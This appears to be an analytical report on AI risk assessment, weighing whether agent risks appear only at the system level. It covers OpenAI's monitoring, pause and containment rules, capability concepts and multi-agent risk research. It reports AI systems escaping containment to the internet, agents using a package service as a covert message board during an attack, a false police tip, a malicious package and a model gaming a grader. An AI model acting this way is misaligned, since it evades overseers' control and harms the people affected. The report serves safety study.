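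In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, inexpensive models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Filling in a web form takes very little ability, so no sensible capability threshold would have caught this. Haiku could cause trouble because it had live access to a site where people might act on what it wrote, and because nobody noticed for two months. Assessors of the system could have asked whether the model needed to submit forms, and who would find out if it submitted a false one.

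The case is not evidence that Anthropic had underestimated Haiku. The frameworks address catastrophic harm, and a false tip in a spam folder is far less serious than that. Even thousands of false tips, which could seriously disrupt a police force, would be far from catastrophic.

The tip also does not show that access alone could lead to a catastrophe. Mythos 5 also had internet access that it was not supposed to have, and it produced a malicious package that could have harmed anyone who installed it. A more capable model can do more damage with the same access, so a rating is still useful for estimating how much damage a mistake in the setting might do.

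### OpenAI's move towards assessing training runs and settings

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's growing abilities by paying more attention to where and how its models run. Some of the measures it has announced are already mandatory for its staff, while others are plans or recommendations.

| Announced in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at Sol's level of capability or higher | Company rule in force |
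| August 18 | Monitor all other use of Astra with tools as well | Company rule in force |
| August 18 | Pause the activity if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | What OpenAI expects of its staff |
| August 18 | Rewrite the Preparedness Framework to cover training and the environments in which models operate | Stated intention |
| September 28 | Write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning | Guideline that OpenAI thinks should become a requirement |
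| November 18 | Train models offline, and be able to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds | Described as current practice |

The first rule in the table applies to a combination of a model and an activity. It would have covered the July tests, since they used tools and one of the models was Sol. It doesn't cover a model at Sol's level that answers questions without tools, or a weaker model with a shell. The rule is closer to assessing a system than a High or Critical rating is, although capability still determines which models it covers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which is a good reason to leave weaker models out.

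The 30-minute rule addresses a failure that better detection alone would not have fixed. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop it. An internal team had also seen signs of the message board in late May. The new rule requires staff to pause the work when they are in doubt, at least for the most serious alerts. OpenAI says it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, but it has not promised a date.

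The September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. A staff member who continued a run without a full safety case would apparently break no published OpenAI rule. Outsiders can still compare OpenAI's later conduct with the guidelines, which state what it thinks responsible developers should do.

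According to its November 18 post, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during the research stage. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI describes these measures as existing practice, which goes further than promising to develop them but does not commit the company to keeping them.

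The August rules did not prevent all later containment failures. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop work when something went wrong. The incident also suggests that a safety argument based on isolation needs regular checking, even if the isolation looked good when staff approved it.

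None of these measures has replaced version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and most exist only in blog posts. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document on its legal duties, allows risk assessment during development and lists investigations of serious incidents as a possible source of evidence, but those provisions are much looser than the new monitoring rule. OpenAI could therefore change on its own most of the measures that would have made the most difference in July.

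Outside assessment may provide some check on this. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Assessors working inside the company can find out whether a monitor is running on a particular test, which they could not learn from any published rating of a model.

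## The argument that agent risks appear only at the system level

Some researchers argue that the risks of AI agents in general, not just those behind the incidents of 2026, appear only at the system level. If they are right, companies cannot find these risks by assessing models, however carefully they do it.

### The argument and three ways to read it

In outline, the argument runs:

1. An agent causes harm only with the help of things outside its model's weights, such as a scaffold, permissions or other agents.
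2. A test of the model leaves those things out.
3. A test of the model therefore cannot reveal the agent's risks, and the system must be the unit of assessment.

The first premise is hard to deny, because weights stored on a disk do nothing. The second is true of tests of the bare model, but not of tests that give the model a shell and a browser. The conclusion also needs a further step, because a test may reveal a danger without reproducing every condition the harm requires. A match manufacturer, for example, can find out how easily a match lights without testing it in every customer's kitchen. The argument works only if outside factors affect the risk in ways that a good test of the model could not predict.

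People who make the argument have at least three different factors in mind:

- On the ability reading, a model's dangerous abilities show only when it has a scaffold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the capabilities and risks of powerful AI increasingly come from scaffolding and computing power at the time of use, as well as from the underlying models.
- On the context reading, the same ability is harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The best-known statement is by Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*.
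- On the interaction reading, new risks arise when many agents deal with one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the fullest account, and Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply the idea to very advanced AI.

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) similarly distinguishes risks that emerge when one agent gets tools from risks that emerge among several agents. A thorough test of one agent could find the first kind and still miss the second.

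### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

"What the AI can do" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects all three readings. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes three meanings. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position.

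A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual capability. If a model cannot add six-digit numbers but can browse the web, adding them is a reachable capability, because the model could find an online calculator.

In symbols, let B(A) be the set of things a system can do with affordances A, and let A₀ be the affordances it has now. The contextual capabilities are B(A₀). The reachable capabilities combine B(A) for every A that the system could obtain starting from A₀, and the absolute capabilities combine B(A) for every possible A. It follows that:

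contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

In the running example, the shell adds command execution to the agent's contextual capabilities, although the weights could already have supported it. Email and copying expand its reachable capabilities further. For example, the agent could email someone who has a password it lacks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that can allocate resources to itself or expand its own privileges because it can create cloud accounts and manage credentials.

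A list of a product's permissions can therefore understate what the product may come to do. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal used by researchers. If it could persuade them to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities would be large even though its contextual ones were small. The capabilities a system can reach depend on the model as well as on the setting.

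Even a system's absolute capabilities can change without any change to the model's weights, because Sharkey and colleagues count system prompts and searchable databases as parts of the system. For example, a prompt that contains the manual for a piece of hacking software may let a system carry out attacks that the model could not manage from its training alone.

Their main recommendation is to audit any proposal to change a system's affordances. This rule would cover the shell, browser and email access in the running example, whether or not anyone expected them to raise the test score.

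### The case for the model as the unit

A developer has the most reason to assess the model when other people can build systems from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune them, remove safety mechanisms or put them in an agent with tools without the developer's knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users can trivially disable any filters that come with the weights. The developer cannot recall the copies, so its own product is only one of many systems that the model makes possible, and much the same is true if the weights are stolen.

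The best reply is that most frontier companies keep their weights on their own servers, where they can monitor use, limit it and cut off customers. They have to guard against theft, but their products are already in use. They need to know what a thief could do with the weights, but that does not tell them whether an agent with access to a customer's email is safe.

Models are also more practical to assess than systems. Products change weekly, and a product with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible tool combinations, even before permissions are considered. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges that even the boundaries of a multi-agent system are hard to define, because its agents and the links between them may change during use. Testers also have to repeat their runs, and the cost can become prohibitive.

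But developers can assess systems without fully testing every combination of parts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the version of every part of an agent, including its tools and approval steps, and setting conditions for release based on the intended use. The developer can then see what has changed and retest only what the change could affect.

Third, one strong test can stand for many products. If a test gives the model every affordance that a product does, then B(A_product) ⊆ B(A_test), so the product cannot do anything that was impossible in the test. A model that truly cannot develop an exploit with a shell, a browser, email and a hundred copies of itself will not develop one in a product that offers only some of these.

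The logic is sound, but testers never observe B(A) directly, only what the model did when they tested it. Sharkey and colleagues note that such tests can show that an ability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. A safety margin helps, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that later enhancements can add more to reasoning models than to other models, because users can often improve reasoning models just by giving them more computing power.

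The inclusion also doesn't cover tendencies. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by finding one setting in which it succeeds, but to show that it has no dangerous tendency, they need a representative sample of the settings in which people will use it. A model could behave well with every tool available but badly in a product with only two of them. OpenAI found, in a preliminary result, that one harmful tendency could fall more than 100-fold with a different harness and prompt, which suggests that such differences can be very large.

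Finally, a regulator with limited staff has to choose which models to examine first. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls it sensible to use a model's capability as a proxy for its risk, since this puts the heaviest duties on the developers of the most dangerous models. It adds that a less advanced model could also pose an unacceptable risk if another developer greatly enhanced it. Capability is therefore a reasonable basis for that choice, but low capability is a poor reason to ignore a model altogether.

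### Dangerous ability and the scaffold

If the argument is about what a model is able to do, it is plainly right about bare models, since a model that cannot run commands cannot carry out a cyberattack. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests how agents behave over several rounds of instructions, describes the object of its evaluation as a model, a harness and an environment together. It treats safety as a property of that combination because different harnesses make different actions available to the same model.

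However, a developer can build a scaffold for testing long before it has a product. Since competent scaffolds often give similar scores, a developer that tries several with a generous token budget should find most of a model's dangerous abilities. On this reading, the claim that agent risks appear only at the system level is false unless "a test of the model" means a test without tools. All three companies' frameworks call for more than that, or at least for significant effort.

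Testers cannot include material that they do not have, such as a customer's private database of laboratory methods, even though it may add to what a system can do. The Carnegie Endowment also notes that powerful systems now combine several underlying models. Even if three models in one product are each below a threshold, the product as a whole may not be.

### Harm that depends on the context

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate their argument with phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, the developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

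They find the same problem in biology, where most of an attacker's questions would also be normal for a researcher to ask. They conclude that defences against misuse must mainly be outside the model, for example email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

This is a good argument about preventing misuse, but it doesn't count against measuring capability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to find out what the best AI now makes possible, so that others can prepare. One of their examples is testing whether AI can automate an entire attack, from studying the victim's social media to taking over an account and hiding the evidence. Capability thresholds for cybersecurity serve a very similar purpose.

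Their claim is primarily about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe objects to blanket statements on either side, because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its deployment.

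The phishing example is weaker now that one agent can write the email, build the fake login page and send the link. The agent's model has the whole scheme in its context, so it is much more likely to recognise the crime. An attacker can avoid this by dividing the work between models. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a strong model with strict safeguards did the difficult parts of a task and a weaker model with few safeguards did the openly harmful ones. When the goal was to produce vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

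For many accidents, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police, context matters even more than it does for misuse, because testing a model's weights cannot show what it has access to.

The claim that agent risks appear only at the system level is therefore partly right if it means that risk depends on context. Nobody can work out how likely or severe the harm from a particular deployment is without knowing what the system can access and who uses it. But a model test can show that a danger exists. It can also provide good evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, in which case the exact permissions matter much less.

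### From one run to 1,200

Some risks look like products of interaction but are really a matter of numbers. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour, which none of the parts shows on its own, from mere accumulation. Suppose that one run of an agent causes harm with probability 0.001. If a company starts 1,200 independent runs, the chance of at least one harm is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

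To learn this, the company needs the probability for one run, measured in a realistic system, and the number of runs it plans. It does not need to test 1,200 agents together. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which lets each query have its own probability pᵢ.

Measuring such a small probability is harder. A test of 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of finding no harm (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it produces the harmful output. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so they fit a curve to the ten highest and extend it to a larger deployment.

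When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for such rare events, but a tenfold error would matter a great deal here. If the true probability of harm per run were 0.0001, the chance of at least one harm in 1,200 runs would be about 11%, whereas if it were 0.01, harm would be almost certain.

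The method assumes queries in deployment resemble those in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach and tests its forecasts on held-out queries from the same collection. An agent that reads email from strangers will eventually receive a message unlike anything in the collection, perhaps because someone designed it that way.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. The table shows what happens to the invented example when they are not.

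| Assumption about the 1,200 runs | Chance of at least one harmful run | Average number of harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with probability 0.001 each | 70% | 1.2 |
| A shared flaw makes all of them fail together, with probability 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Independent at first, but half of the other runs join in after any harm | 70% | About 420 |
| Shared information raises each run's probability to 0.005 before any harm occurs | 99.8% | 6 |

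With a shared flaw, harm is much less likely, but when it occurs it affects every run. This is a realistic concern for copies of one model, which may fail in the same way because they have the same training. It is also a reason to study the weights closely, because one fault in them could affect every product at once.

The last two rows are more like what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. A forecast based on separate runs would have seemed reasonable until the agents began to communicate. It would then have been wrong about both the number of harmful runs and the chance of harm in each.

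### Risks that arise between agents

Hammond and colleagues describe three kinds of failure that can happen only when there is more than one agent. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

The "confused deputy" problem is a simple example. An agent that is not allowed to read payroll files asks one that is, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. Each agent might pass a test of its own permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that developers should test the whole system in a controlled environment and over many rounds, because such failures often take time to develop.

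Other work from 2026 generalises the point. *Institutional AI* (2026) states that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default", and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) offers a formal framework in which safe components can combine into an unsafe system. For example, if a leak requires reading a secret file and sending an email, an agent that can do only one of these cannot cause it, but two agents that can each do a different one can cause it together if they can communicate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of agents failed while competing for resources, passing work along a chain or making joint decisions, and found that safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent these failures.

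The leak also shows a limit of the argument. An assessor who knows what each agent can do and which agents can communicate could predict the danger without running the system. Assessors still have to examine the system, but they may not need to test it fully.

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, focus on what groups of agents can do rather than on how they fail. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are each much more limited. In their example, four agents together can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One coordinates the work, a second finds the news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends.

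The example is weaker than it looks, because each agent mainly lacks the others' tools. A single agent with search, a document reader and a way to run code could attempt the whole report. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that cheap specialists will often be more attractive than one expensive generalist, which could produce large networks of agents even if a single strong model could do the same work.

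Some evidence also suggests that groups of agents add less ability than people often think. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems and found that the groups were, on average, 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. In one of the studies, a debate among five agents was right more often than a single attempt (71.5% versus 67.0%), but less often than a simple majority vote among five answers with no discussion (74.7%).

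*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar result for questions that require combining several facts. Single agents did at least as well as groups when both had the same reasoning budget. If this holds more widely, a developer could learn much of what a group can do by giving one agent the group's whole budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves when this substitute might fail. If every agent has the same information, discussion cannot add any, but it can if they hold different pieces. Suppose three agents each know one random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Any two of them can only guess, but all three together can always answer correctly. The agents must also share and use their information well, and in an experiment with divided evidence, debating agents did worse than chance.

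OpenAI's agents in July worked on different tasks in separate environments, so each had something different to contribute. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced agents had shown collective agency, meaning that the group acted like an agent with abilities or goals of its own. METR has since found that the July agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. This finding is much better evidence for the interaction reading than the financial report is, although it comes from one incident.

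*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that the pattern of connections between agents determines safety and the model weights do not. In the paper's examples, groups made decisions that depended mainly on the order in which the agents spoke, and early judgements spread whether or not they were correct. These are real problems that a test of one agent would miss. But they do not show that the weights don't matter, and the July attack still needed a capable model.

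An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, takes the more moderate view that multi-agent systems are less a separate risk than a catalyst for other risks. This view fits the July attack, which was still a cyberattack, but it fits collusion less well, because the cooperation itself is the harm.

The claim that agent risks appear only at the system level is most defensible for failures that consist of what passes between agents. Even for these failures, a developer can learn something from small experiments with its own model. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on documents about manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. The model tried to manipulate the score in 4% of cases when it was told that another model would do the scoring, and never when it was told that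 people would, so a test that didn't mention another model would have missed this behavior.

Assessing each product as sold would solve only part of the problem, because the relevant system may be larger than any one product. If several retailers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high, no retailer controls the whole system or can see inside the others' agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may have to test their agents together, and that governments could help where commercial secrecy makes this difficult. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards on each agent, but would also monitor networks of agents by tracking the hardest tasks that groups can complete and looking for stable clusters that work closely together.
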